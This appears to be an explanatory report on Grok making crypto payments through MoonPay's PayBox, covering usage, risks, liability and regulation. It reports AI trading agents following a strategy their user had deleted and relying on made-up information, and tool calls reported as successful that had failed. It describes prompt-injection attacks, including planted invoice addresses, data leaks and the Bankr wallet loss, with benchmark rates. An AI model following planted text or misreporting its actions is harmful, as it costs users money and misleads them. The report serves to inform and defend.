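|---|---|
| Grok | About 60% |
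| Users' own command-line tools | About 22% |
| Claude | 13% |
| Perplexity | 3.5% |
| ChatGPT | 1.5% |

Grok's share was about 40 times ChatGPT's, even though far more people use ChatGPT. Grok's users may be more interested in crypto, or the built-in button may have made Coinbase easier to connect. A few very active traders could also have produced the result if the total volume was small. Coinbase does not appear to have published that total, so Grok's 60% could represent thousands of dollars or many millions. It also does not appear to have published shares for later weeks.

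It's unclear what the percentages measure. Daodu describes them as shares of trading activity, but Coinbase labeled the data "Where agentic traders come from", which might mean they count traders rather than the value of their trades. Coinbase also hasn't said which coins the agents bought.

These shares cover trades in Coinbase accounts. PayBox users trade from their own wallets, so a PayBox swap would not appear in Coinbase's figures even if the user had asked Grok to make it.

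MoonPay does not appear to have published any user or transaction numbers for PayBox, in Grok or elsewhere, and Grigera Naón's report on the Grok launch includes none. Outsiders would struggle to count PayBox's transactions on the blockchain because they look like any other wallet's.

There is no good figure for how many people use Link in Grok Bot either. Stripe reports that Link has more than 300 million users, but that includes everyone who uses it to check out online. Stripe does not say how many have connected an agent.

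Figures for AI payments in general can also mislead about how much money is involved. *코인베이스, AI 에이전트 결제 1억7600만 건인데 거래액은 7300만 달러 그쳐* (채, 2026), on the Korean news site Wikitree, reported 176 million payments by AI agents, worth only $73 million in total. The average of about 41 cents fits software paying for small pieces of data better than people buying flights or $100 of crypto. These figures cover payments, not trades on Coinbase, so they can't provide the total needed to calculate Grok's share.

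## What happens when Grok is deceived or makes a mistake?

Grok can lose a PayBox user's money by following an instruction someone else planted, by misunderstanding the user, or by making a poor trade that the user asked for. PayBox checks each request against the user's rules, but MoonPay doesn't describe any check against the user's conversation with Grok. A payment that fits the rules can therefore go through even if the user never wanted it.

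| Failure | What PayBox can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grok follows a planted instruction | A payment that exceeds a limit, goes outside the grant or surprises the user | A payment within the limits, or one that looks like what the user expected |
| Grok misunderstands the user | A wrong amount, network or address, if it breaks a rule or the user spots it | A small error in autonomous mode, or an address the user can't recognise |
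| The trade is a poor one | A trade that exceeds a limit | A bad token, price or moment to buy |

### Instructions planted by someone else

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an AI reads, and the AI treats that text as an instruction. A language model receives the user's request and a web page as one sequence of text, so it can confuse the two. The planted text could be on a restaurant's website, in a token's description or in an email that Grok reads through its Gmail connector.

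Suppose a user asks Grok to pay a $40 invoice in USDC, but a thief has planted their own address on the page with the invoice. Grok might then request a payment to the thief, with the correct amount and network. PayBox would show the address on the approval screen, but the user may not know the correct one. If the user approved the request with their passkey, they would authorise a payment to the thief.

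When PayBox launched, Viktor Bulanek, founder of the security firm Penetrify, told Jaupi (2026), in *MoonPay Lets ChatGPT, Claude Move Crypto*, that a good prompt injection makes the malicious payment look like the one the user meant to make. MoonPay's Neeraj Prasad told Jaupi that the user gets a pop-up to approve or deny every transaction. But autonomous mode doesn't ask for approval each time, and a pop-up doesn't address Bulanek's concern about users approving the wrong payment.

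Approval works better against payments the user isn't expecting. A request to send $500 is suspicious if it arrives while the user is asking Grok about restaurants. In autonomous mode, only the limits protect the user.

Spending limits don't protect passwords and other secrets, because leaking a secret involves no payment for PayBox to block. Once PayBox has released a secret to Grok, planted instructions might cause Grok to pass it on. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported on 20 August that planted instructions could make Grok leak chats and other personal information, and that xAI had known about the problem since June but had not fixed it.

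### How often do planted instructions work?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 AI models, including Grok 4. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

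Attacks worked most often, 4.8% of the time, on models using tools for tasks like shopping or managing finances. Grok uses PayBox in the same way. When the researchers tried a selection of successful attacks on every model, Grok 4 was among the more resistant, along with OpenAI's models but behind Anthropic's.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound. Contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and the organisers asked for protective filters to be turned off. Someone planting text on a public web page would have to guess what its visitors' assistants can do. The rates are also per attack, not per purchase. Grok may never read hostile text for a person who buys crypto once a month, but if it did once, a 4.8% success rate would give the attack about a 1 in 21 chance of working.

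xAI's own results are less reassuring. It uses a test called AgentDojo, which measures how often planted instructions mislead a model that is using tools. For Grok 4.1, xAI (2025) reported a success rate of 5% with the model's extended reasoning on and 1% with it off. For the next version, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 33%. The newer model isn't necessarily worse, because xAI may have changed the attacks or the set-up, but the card doesn't explain the rise. It says that safety training greatly improved the system's robustness, which is hard to square with the figure beside it.

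The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) includes a test of jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, but no test of prompt injection. SpaceXAI had not yet added Grok 4.6 to its consumer apps then, so the first PayBox users in Grok may have had an older model. Both model cards warn against letting Grok make high-stakes financial decisions without human oversight. A $10 purchase is hardly high-stakes, but a user who gives Grok autonomous control of their savings would be ignoring that warning.

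Later tests don't suggest the problem has gone away. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in compliance documents in November and found average success rates from 89.7% for a small open model to 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The tests involved no payments, so these rates provide little evidence about PayBox, but even the most resistant of the five models sometimes followed planted text. The security company Gray Swan has kept repeating its contest, most recently in August. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the scenarios include attempts to cause unintended financial transactions.

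### The loss from Grok's Bankr wallet

In May 2026, a wallet linked to Grok lost 3 billion DRB tokens. The wallet belonged to a different service, Bankr, whose users can trade and send tokens by posting instructions on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, and had created this one for Grok's account.

Bankr reported on 4 May that it had sent the DRB tokens. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* valued them at $155,000 to $200,000, BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* at about $174,000 at the time, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* at $150,000 to $200,000. The estimates probably differ because DRB is a small, volatile token.

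A stranger got Grok to post text that Bankr's software read as a payment order, and Bankr signed the transfer without anyone stealing a private key. Bankr treated posts from an X account as instructions from the wallet's owner. That is reasonable for most accounts, but Grok's account publishes replies to strangers, who can influence what it writes.

Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the software ignored Grok's replies so that one AI couldn't pass harmful instructions to another. Bankr left that block out when it rewrote the software, but has since added a stronger one. Account owners can also turn off payments triggered by replies on X.

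0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. At BeInCrypto's valuation, the remaining 20% was worth about $35,000. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon after receiving them. Bankr couldn't reverse the transfer, so the recovery depended on people agreeing to return the money.

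### Would PayBox have prevented it?

PayBox takes requests from assistants the user has connected, not from public posts. The connection shows that a request came from the user's Grok, but not that the user wanted the payment. If planted text misleads Grok in a private chat, the resulting request arrives over the same connection as a genuine one.

In approve-every-time mode, a request to send 3 billion tokens to an unfamiliar address would probably have appeared on the owner's phone before the transfer happened. An owner who had asked for nothing would have had good reason to deny it. People do miss dangerous requests, as they did in Anthropic's test of coding assistants, but this one would have been unusually easy to spot. Grok's Bankr wallet, however, had no owner to review requests. According to 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered it, and whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled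 the wallet.

In autonomous mode, the loss would depend on the user's limits. A working cap of $200 a day would have limited the first day's loss to $200, or about 0.1% of $174,000. But PayBox would need a price for DRB to apply a dollar limit, and MoonPay hasn't said where it gets prices for obscure tokens or what happens if it can't find one. A user can avoid relying on a price by allowing only the contracts of tokens they intend to use, since a request to send DRB would then fall outside the grant. MoonPay also recommends starting with a single wallet and a low limit.

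No loss from a PayBox wallet appears to have become public as of early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that PayBox is safe, because the service is about four months old and MoonPay hasn't said how many people use it. A payment approved by mistake would also look like any other transfer on the blockchain, so small losses could easily go unreported.

### When Grok misunderstands the user

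A payment can go wrong even if nobody attacks Grok. A user who types "sell 50 of SOL" might mean $50 worth or 50 tokens, which would be worth $6,250 at $125 each. In autonomous mode, a $200 limit would stop the larger sale. In the other modes, the user would see the amount on the approval screen. A smaller error, such as buying $120 of SOL instead of $100, could stay under the limit and go unnoticed.

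Tokens are easy to confuse because anyone can create one with a familiar name. The contract address identifies the real token, so comparing it with the address on the issuer's website is more reliable than checking the name. Limiting the grant to known contracts would catch this mistake even when nobody is watching.

A transfer can also go out on the wrong network. Ethereum and the six similar networks that MoonPay listed at launch use the same address format, so a transfer can look valid on any of them. If the recipient uses an ordinary wallet, they can usually find the tokens by switching networks. If the address belongs to an exchange that doesn't accept deposits on that network, the money may be difficult or impossible to recover. Solana's addresses look different, so a transfer that confuses Solana with Ethereum should fail before any money moves.

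The best protection against a wrong recipient address is to compare the whole address with one the recipient supplied directly. Sending a dollar first also works, if the user waits for the recipient to confirm that it arrived. PayBox's lock on approved details doesn't help if the address was wrong from the start.

There doesn't seem to be a published error rate for Grok with PayBox. The closest evidence is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a study of other AI agents that managed money. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. On another platform, the share of trades in which agents relied on made-up information fell from 13.3% to 6.1% over three weeks.

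Those agents ran for weeks and accumulated instructions and notes, so a single purchase in a new chat should carry less of this risk. Asking Grok to "go ahead" is riskier in an old chat that contains several abandoned plans.

An assistant can also be wrong about what has already happened. In one of the researchers' tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. Grok could tell a user that a swap had gone through when it hadn't. It would cost the user more if Grok wrongly concluded that a payment had failed and sent it again. The user can check PayBox's log, which is a better record than Grok's reply, and can also look up a transfer on the blockchain.

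Typing a limit into the chat gives less protection than setting one in PayBox. Barton and colleagues compared two platforms that let users choose settings and write a strategy. On one, the settings restrained agents even when the written strategy called for more trading. On the other, agents routinely followed the written strategy and traded far more often than they would have under the settings. PayBox enforces its limits outside Grok, so they should hold even if Grok ignores or misreads the conversation.

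### When the trade is a poor one

PayBox has no documented check on whether a trade is a good idea. If a user asks for $100 of SOL and the price then halves, both Grok and PayBox have worked correctly. Grok's trading skill matters only when the user leaves some of the decision to it, such as which token to buy or when to sell.

The most detailed evidence on AI trading comes from the DX Research Group, which ran both platforms that Barton and colleagues studied. The results are more credible because they are unfavorable to the group's own products.

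| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505, each with its own account | 500 to 599 in total |
| Money | Real | Mostly simulated |
| What they traded | 12 memecoins, which are tokens based on jokes or trends | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Main AI model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.7-plus |
| Outcome | The median account returned 49% of what its owner put in, and 16.2% made a profit | The agents lost $217,000 in total by 26 July |

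Someone who had put ETH into DX Terminal Pro and held it would have kept all of it. The median account did far worse. Together, owners withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited, so the heaviest losses were probably in smaller accounts, or some owners left much of their ETH untraded.

Fees account for some of the losses. DX Terminal Pro charged 2.3% per swap, so buying and selling a token cost about 4.5% even if its price didn't move. Doing this 15 times with a whole account would halve its value. At the 0.8% swap fee assumed earlier for PayBox, buying and selling would cost about 1.6%, which is tolerable for an occasional purchase but not for an agent that trades every day.

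On DXAP, the agents would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Only 15% were ahead over a week in August, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The simulation left out some real trading costs, so real results would probably have been worse. But these agents typically borrowed to take positions five times their stake, while a PayBox user who buys SOL outright can't be liquidated.

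Users who borrow through Kamino are in a more similar situation. The researchers tried making DXAP's agents calculate how far each position was from liquidation before opening it. The agents that did so took positions just as large as before, and 5.8% of those positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. The researchers think the calculation was mostly a sign that an agent already planned an aggressive trade. A PayBox user who asks Grok for a loan's liquidation price therefore still has to decide whether to borrow less.

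A better model might not choose better trades. Researchers replayed 416 market situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. When they repeated some situations and required the models to pick a trade each time, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90% to 95%. On average, the choices were about as good as random ones. Grok wasn't in this test, but its users should be wary of giving much weight to a single confident recommendation.

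The options that software shows an agent can affect its choices more than its reasoning does. DXAP displayed nine assets in a list of the day's biggest movers, and agents chose from that list 46.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% expected from random choice. PayBox's tools might steer Grok similarly if they return a short list of popular tokens. Agents that use the same model can also make the same trade at about the same time. On DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. Buying like this tends to raise the price for later buyers.

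Other trading tests had similar results, with some exceptions. *AI-Trader* (2025) found that most agents struggled to turn general reasoning into profit, especially in crypto. One model, MiniMax-M2, gained 9.56% in stocks, well above the 1.87% gain of QQQ, a fund that tracks large Nasdaq companies, but the best of several models can do that well partly by luck. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), models that ranked highly on a general leaderboard did not trade better in live markets. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that results depended more on the software around a model than on the model itself.

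There is little evidence on Grok in particular. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) included Grok 4.1 Fast in a test of designing trading strategies, and Gemini 3 Pro led on most measures. Designing a strategy is a different task from placing live trades. In a better-known contest, Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures. According to *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), the models traded without human intervention, which is very different from how someone would use Grok to buy $100 of crypto.

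These tests are mainly a reason not to ask Grok to pick tokens or trade often. They have little bearing on someone who decides to buy SOL and uses Grok to place the order. On DX Terminal Pro, owners who gave concrete, numerical instructions were 4.2 times as likely as the typical owner to make a profit, though they may simply have been more experienced. With PayBox, a precise instruction such as "Swap 100 PYUSD for SOL on Solana" also leaves Grok little to decide, and the user can check the amount and network on the approval screen.

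## Who bears the loss when a transaction goes wrong?

Users will usually bear the loss when a PayBox crypto transaction goes wrong. MoonPay refers card disputes to the user's card provider. But wallet transactions are irreversible, so MoonPay advises users to protect themselves with approval modes and spending limits.

Who bears the loss can depend on whether the thief steals the card or the crypto. If a thief uses a stolen card to buy $100 of PYUSD, the card company will normally refund the cardholder. If the cardholder buys the PYUSD and a thief takes it from their wallet the next day, the card company has no obvious reason to pay, because MoonPay delivered what the customer ordered.

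### What users agree to

Several contracts can apply to one purchase. Launchpad, a British Virgin Islands company in the MoonPay group, provides PayBox. Americans who buy crypto by card deal with MoonPay USA under MoonPay's *USA Terms of Use* (2026). British and EU customers deal with other companies in the group. Grok and Grok Bot each have their own terms.

SpaceXAI now calls itself SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, in its consumer terms. The current version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) dates from 27 October. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, on the site of an affiliated company, add conditions for Grok Bot.

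| Contract | Who answers for AI errors and unauthorised use | Most the company would pay | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayBox | The user, for anything within the grant | Nothing, with narrow exceptions | Arbitration based in the British Virgin Islands |
| MoonPay USA | The user, except for some errors involving a MoonPay cash balance | The value of the crypto or $20,000, whichever is lower | Arbitration or small claims court, unless the user opts out of arbitration |
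| Grok | The user | $100 or what the user has paid, whichever is higher | Texas courts, or Irish courts for Europeans |
| Grok Bot | The user, even for actions they didn't intend | Nothing, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | As in the user's main agreement |

PayBox's terms treat an assistant's request as authorised "whether or not you reviewed it", provided the assistant used valid credentials and the request is within the permissions the user granted. This would include a payment Grok was tricked into making by planted text. MoonPay also refuses refunds for fraud and mistakes, and excludes liability for lost crypto even if Launchpad was negligent. The exceptions are death, personal injury, fraud and any liability the law doesn't allow a company to exclude.

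Suppose the user sets a $50 limit and a fault makes PayBox sign a $500 payment. The clause wouldn't apply, because the payment was outside the grant. Launchpad would also have broken its promise to allow only permitted or approved operations. But the contract also excludes liability for breach of contract, so the user would have to persuade an arbitrator that this exclusion is unenforceable.

The contract requires a month of informal negotiation, then arbitration under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration, which typically costs thousands of pounds. Few people would go through that for $450, and users can't combine their claims. They also have no complaints body to turn to, because Launchpad's services are unregulated, although the company aims to answer complaints within 30 days.

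MoonPay USA nominally accepts more liability, but its formula for damages favours the company. It values lost crypto at the lowest price between the start of the claim and the award. If it wrongly caused a user to lose 10 SOL worth $1,200, and SOL fell from $120 to $80 in that time and then recovered to $150, the user could claim only $800.

Neither MoonPay nor SpaceXSI accepts responsibility for financial advice. Launchpad states that an AI's output is not investment advice and doesn't reflect MoonPay's views, and SpaceXSI tells users not to treat Grok's answers as professional advice. SpaceXSI also makes users responsible for Grok's dealings with financial institutions. It gives them one year to bring a federal claim and two years and a day to bring a state claim. Its cap on liability doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

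People who use Grok inside X fall under X's terms instead. According to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), since 9 October users have been responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf. An earlier version of the terms, quoted by ConductAtlas, capped X's liability at $100 or six months of the user's payments, whichever was higher.

Courts may not enforce all of these terms. A contract with MoonPay can't remove a cardholder's legal rights against their bank. British and EU courts can also disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts, and a company that targets consumers there generally can't avoid the protections of the consumers' home country by choosing foreign law. SpaceXSI accepts this in its terms for Europeans, which make it liable for foreseeable losses and for breaking the agreement. PayBox's contract has only a general exception for liability that the law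 doesn't let a company exclude.

### Unauthorised payments, mistakes and deception

Payment law distinguishes between three ways a user can lose $500. If a thief sends the money from the user's account, the payment is unauthorised. If the user meant to send $50 but typed an extra zero, they authorised the payment by mistake. If they sent the money to a fraudster posing as their landlord, they authorised the payment because they were deceived.

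The law protects people best against unauthorised payments. Refunds after a mistake usually depend on the recipient's cooperation, and the rules on deception vary by country. The main protections are:

| Payment rules | A thief pays | The user is tricked into paying | Transfers from a self-custodial wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank transfers and debit cards | The customer loses at most $50 if they report a lost card or device within two business days | Usually no refund | Probably not covered |
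| US credit cards | The customer loses at most $50 | A refund is possible if goods don't arrive as agreed | Not covered |
| UK | The customer usually loses at most £35 | Banks refund most domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 | Not covered |
| EU | The customer usually loses at most €50 | No general right to a refund | Probably not covered |

An AI agent doesn't fit clearly into these categories. If the user asks Grok to send $50 and it sends $500, the user wanted to make a payment, but not for that amount. A bank then has to decide whether the user's permission covered Grok's mistake.

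### Does giving an AI access count as authorisation in the US?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit cards and most consumer bank transfers. They define an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit.

There is an exception for people who hand over their card or login. If a man gives his sister his debit card to buy $50 of groceries and she spends $500, he is responsible for the full $500, unless he has already told the bank that she may no longer use the card. *Agentic AI Payments* (Goldberg and Lynham, 2026), a white paper for the Consumer Bankers Association, warns that this exception might also make consumers liable for their AI agents' mistakes. The association represents banks, which would benefit from that reading.

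Lande (2026), writing for the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warned that AI agents could "dramatically increase bank liability" under the same rules. Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants handle disputed payments, pointed out that Regulation E doesn't state whether an AI agent is a "person" to whom a consumer can give authority.

For ordinary mistakes, it may not matter much whether Grok counts as a person or a tool, because the bank avoids liability either way. If Grok counts as a person, the user gave it access and is responsible when it overspends. If Grok is only a tool, the user initiated the payment through it, as they would through a banking app. Goldberg and Lynham's reading therefore seems stronger for an agent that misunderstands its user.

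A payment caused by planted instructions is harder to classify. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the customer's card or login through fraud or robbery. A customer could argue that hijacking Grok is much the same. The bank could reply that the hijacker never obtained the login and that Grok used access the customer had given it. No court seems to have ruled on this.

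Business payments follow different rules. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment, even if it was unauthorised. PayBox's contract has a similar effect on consumers but doesn't require the procedure to be commercially reasonable.

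### Does Regulation E cover crypto wallets?

Regulation E applies to transfers of "funds" from a consumer's "account" at a financial institution, so a PayBox user would have to show that all three terms apply. In 2023, a federal judge in New York allowed a customer of the exchange Uphold to pursue a claim under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, finding that cryptocurrency can count as funds. But Uphold held its customers' crypto, while MoonPay says PayBox doesn't hold or move anyone's money. MoonPay would therefore argue that there is no account and no financial institution.

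The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried to settle part of this question in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Electronic Fund Transfers* (2025) proposed interpreting existing law so that Regulation E would apply to newer ways of paying. According to O'Melveny's *CFPB's Proposed Interpretative Rule and Request for Information* (2025), "funds" would have included stablecoins and similar assets that people use to pay for things, and "accounts" would have included crypto wallets and video game accounts.

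The American Bankers Association asked the CFPB in March to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the agency hadn't used the proper channel for such an expansion (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The CFPB withdrew it on 15 May, explaining that further work did not fit its "current agency needs, priorities, or objectives" (Orrick, *CFPB withdraws EFT interpretive rule*, 2025). Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that the CFPB had left open the possibility of further action.

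With the proposed rule withdrawn, it is still up to the courts whether the act covers crypto. The rule might not have covered PayBox anyway, because a company would still have had to qualify as a financial institution. A company that holds customers' stablecoins would have qualified much more clearly.

A new federal rule doesn't seem close. The CFPB's 2026 agenda continues a shift toward deregulation, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. The Bank Policy Institute (2026) reported that Representative Bill Foster asked in June whether Congress needed to clarify what happens when an agent makes an unauthorised payment.

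### Credit cards

US credit card customers can dispute a charge if someone used their card without authority or the merchant didn't deliver what it agreed to. The test for authority includes "implied or apparent authority", which is broader than the "actual authority" in Regulation E. Someone who lets an AI use their card may therefore find it harder to call the charge unauthorised. Chargeflow notes that nobody has tested this for AI agents.

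For crypto bought through MoonPay, these rights cover the card payment but not what happens to the tokens afterwards. A customer has a good case if the PYUSD never arrives, but not if they later send it to the wrong address. Disputing the card charge in that second case could make things worse, because Launchpad reserves the right to pursue customers for losses from chargebacks.

Card companies are also starting to set rules for AI agents. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register with it and to verify the user's instruction. If PayBox adds stored cards, the record of that verification could help a bank show that the user authorised a purchase, or help the user show that Grok went beyond their instruction.

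### The UK and the EU

In the UK and the EU, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way they agreed with their bank. Consent can cover a series of payments, so a customer who approves a spending limit for an AI agent has probably consented to the payments within it. It is less clear whether that consent covers payments the agent made because someone hijacked it. The UK Treasury has launched a consultation on agent payments, according to Chargeflow.

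The UK protects victims of deception unusually well. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most customers tricked by fraudsters into making a domestic bank transfer. The customer's bank and the receiving bank share the cost, and the customer may have to bear the first £100.

However, a PayBox user could easily miss out on this protection. Suppose a fraudster persuades a customer to buy £1,000 of crypto and send it to an address the fraudster controls. The bank transfer goes to a genuine seller, which delivers the crypto to the customer's own wallet. The fraud happens when the customer then sends the crypto to the fraudster on the blockchain, where the reimbursement rules don't apply.

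The EU doesn't yet have an equivalent rule. EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 on a payments regulation that will require refunds when a fraudster impersonates the customer's bank, but not when a fraudster poses as a landlord or plants an address on an invoice.

UK payment rules don't generally treat stablecoins as funds, while EU law treats a stablecoin tied to one official currency as electronic money. EU payment rules can therefore cover a company that holds and transfers such tokens for its customers. They probably don't cover a wallet that the user controls, because no company is holding an account for the user. PayBox's undisclosed key arrangements could matter, since a court might disagree with MoonPay's view that users control their wallets.

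### Five cases

These cases involve crypto in a PayBox wallet, unless the table mentions a bank or card:

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss | Possible remedy | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves a wrong amount | The user | Ask the recipient to return the difference | Fairly settled |
| The user approves a transfer to a fraudster's address | The user | Report it to the police and, for a stablecoin, ask the issuer to freeze the tokens | Fairly settled for crypto, although the UK protects many bank transfers |
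| An autonomous trade loses money within its limits | The user | None for an ordinary fall in price | Settled if Grok followed the user's instructions, less so if someone hijacked it |
| A thief uses the user's device | The user for crypto, but usually the bank for a card or bank payment | Use the kill switch and report any bank or card payments immediately | Clear in PayBox's contract, but US courts could still apply Regulation E |
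| A flaw at MoonPay or Kamino destroys funds | The user, unless a company compensates them or a court orders it to | Complaint, then arbitration for PayBox | The least settled |

In the first case, the user's chances of recovering the money depend mostly on who received it. A friend can send back $450, and a shop might. If the mistake was in a swap, the user can trade the tokens back, but has to pay the fees again and accept the new price.

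Theft is the clearest example of the protection people give up by holding money in a crypto wallet. Suppose someone steals an American user's unlocked phone and takes $2,000 from their bank account. If the user tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, they lose at most $50. Waiting longer can raise this to $500, and the loss can be unlimited if they don't report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the bank sending a statement. If the thief takes $2,000 of USDC from PayBox instead, the user bears the whole loss under their contract, however quickly they report it.

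In autonomous mode, the thief wouldn't even need the passkey to spend within the limits, and PayBox's contract would treat those payments as authorised.

In the fifth case, the user's claim depends on which company's software failed. MoonPay warns users that flaws in other companies' blockchain programs could destroy all their crypto, and it doesn't accept liability for them. A user who lost USDC in Kamino would therefore have a weak claim against MoonPay. If MoonPay's own software released the keys, the user would have a better argument that excluding all liability was unfair, especially in Europe. MoonPay might also compensate users to protect its reputation, but it hasn't promised to.

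PayBox's log probably doesn't include the user's conversation with Grok, so before deleting anything, it's a good idea to save both as evidence for any dispute, along with any web page or invoice that may have misled Grok.

### Should providers be liable?

The CFPB under its former director, Rohit Chopra, made the clearest official case for stronger protection. Payments Dive reported that the agency wanted people who used new payment apps to keep their rights to dispute errors and avoid liability for unauthorised transfers. To a customer, $100 of a stablecoin can serve the same purpose as $100 in a bank account, so it's odd for a theft to cost them $50 if the money is in the bank and all of it if it's in the stablecoin.

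MoonPay would have more reason to prevent these losses if it had to pay for some of them. It can improve the approval screen, block suspicious addresses and spread the cost of fraud across all its customers. An individual can do little beyond reading each request carefully, and experiments show that people often miss the bad ones.

MoonPay and SpaceXSI take the opposite position in their contracts. MoonPay argues that users choose which assistants to connect and what each may do, and that Launchpad can't see the instructions users give Grok. This is a reasonable objection to making MoonPay pay for every bad trade. A user could let Grok gamble, keep the profits and claim that any losses were unauthorised. A provider facing such claims might raise its fees or remove autonomous mode.

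In *RegFi Episode 92*, an Orrick podcast, Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association discussed how to extend current consumer protections to AI agents. The association's white paper warned that agents might use new payment systems with fewer protections. PayBox's crypto payments are already an example.

The argument for holding users responsible is strongest when losses follow from their own choices, such as buying a token that falls in price or setting a spending limit too high. It is much weaker when PayBox ignores a limit or MoonPay fails to protect a key, since users can't inspect or control either company's system. MoonPay's contract makes users bear almost all of these losses, including those caused by MoonPay's negligence, which is far more than the argument can justify.

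## Which financial rules apply, and where?

Someone who buys USDC through Grok and then lends it on Kamino uses several services, and financial law treats each one separately. Only selling crypto for money clearly requires a licence or registration in all of the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia. For the other services, it is less clear who the regulated party is, or whether there is one.

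| Part of the service | Who would need a licence or registration? |
|---|---|
| Selling crypto for money | The MoonPay company that makes the sale |
| Providing the wallet | Usually nobody if only the user can move the assets, otherwise a MoonPay company |
| Arranging a swap | Possibly MoonPay, depending on the token and how much PayBox decides |
| Giving access to lending | Possibly MoonPay or the people who run Kamino's markets |
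| Promoting crypto | Whoever makes the promotion, usually MoonPay |
| Recommending a trade | SpaceXAI, if anyone |

These answers apply general rules to a new product, and a regulator could disagree with them. MoonPay describes PayBox as "a control plane for credentials, not a payment processor or custodian". Under that description, many of the rules would not apply to it. But regulators look at what a service does, regardless of how its provider describes it.

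### MoonPay's licences

MoonPay's licences mostly concern the sale of crypto. New York's Department of Financial Services granted it a BitLicense, the state's licence for crypto businesses, in June 2025 and a trust charter that November. The Dutch markets regulator authorised MoonPay in December 2024 under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), the EU's main crypto law. A company with MiCA authorisation in one member state can serve customers in all of them. In the UK, MoonPay registered with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in 2022 under the money-laundering rules. This registration covers identity checks and suspicious payments but gives customers no right to compensation if the company fails.

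Each licence belongs to a particular company and covers particular activities. Launchpad, the MoonPay company that provides PayBox, describes its services as unregulated, so the New York trust charter doesn't protect USDC in a PayBox wallet. Users can look up the company named in their contract on the FCA's public register, the EU's list of authorised crypto companies or NMLS, the database of US state licences.

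### The United States

A company that sells crypto for dollars is generally a money transmitter under federal law. It has to register with the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, and most states also require a licence.

FinCEN's 2019 guidance treats wallet companies that hold customers' crypto as money transmitters, but not companies that only supply wallet software. For cases in between, FinCEN considers who owns the crypto, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the network, and whether the company has "total independent control". Under this guidance, a company that holds one of two necessary keys is not a money transmitter, because it can't move the crypto alone.

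PayBox fits that description if MoonPay can't produce a signature without the user. If MoonPay runs every enclave that holds a key share, FinCEN could argue that splitting the key doesn't change who controls the money. States have their own definitions and don't have to follow FinCEN's.

**Is the token a security?** Brokers and advisers who deal with a token that is a security may have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In March 2026, the SEC (2026) published an interpretation of how securities law applies to crypto, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, agreed to follow it. According to Proskauer's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets*, the interpretation sorts crypto assets into five categories and names SOL as a "digital commodity", which is not a security. Payment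 stablecoins issued under the GENIUS Act, the federal stablecoin law of 2025, are not securities either. Other stablecoins need case-by-case analysis.

An ordinary swap of USDC for SOL is therefore probably not a securities transaction. However, a token that isn't a security can still be sold as part of an "investment contract", which is a security. Under the test from *Howey*, a 1946 Supreme Court case, an investment contract exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) gives the example of an issuer that sells a token while promising to develop new features and explaining how holders will profit.

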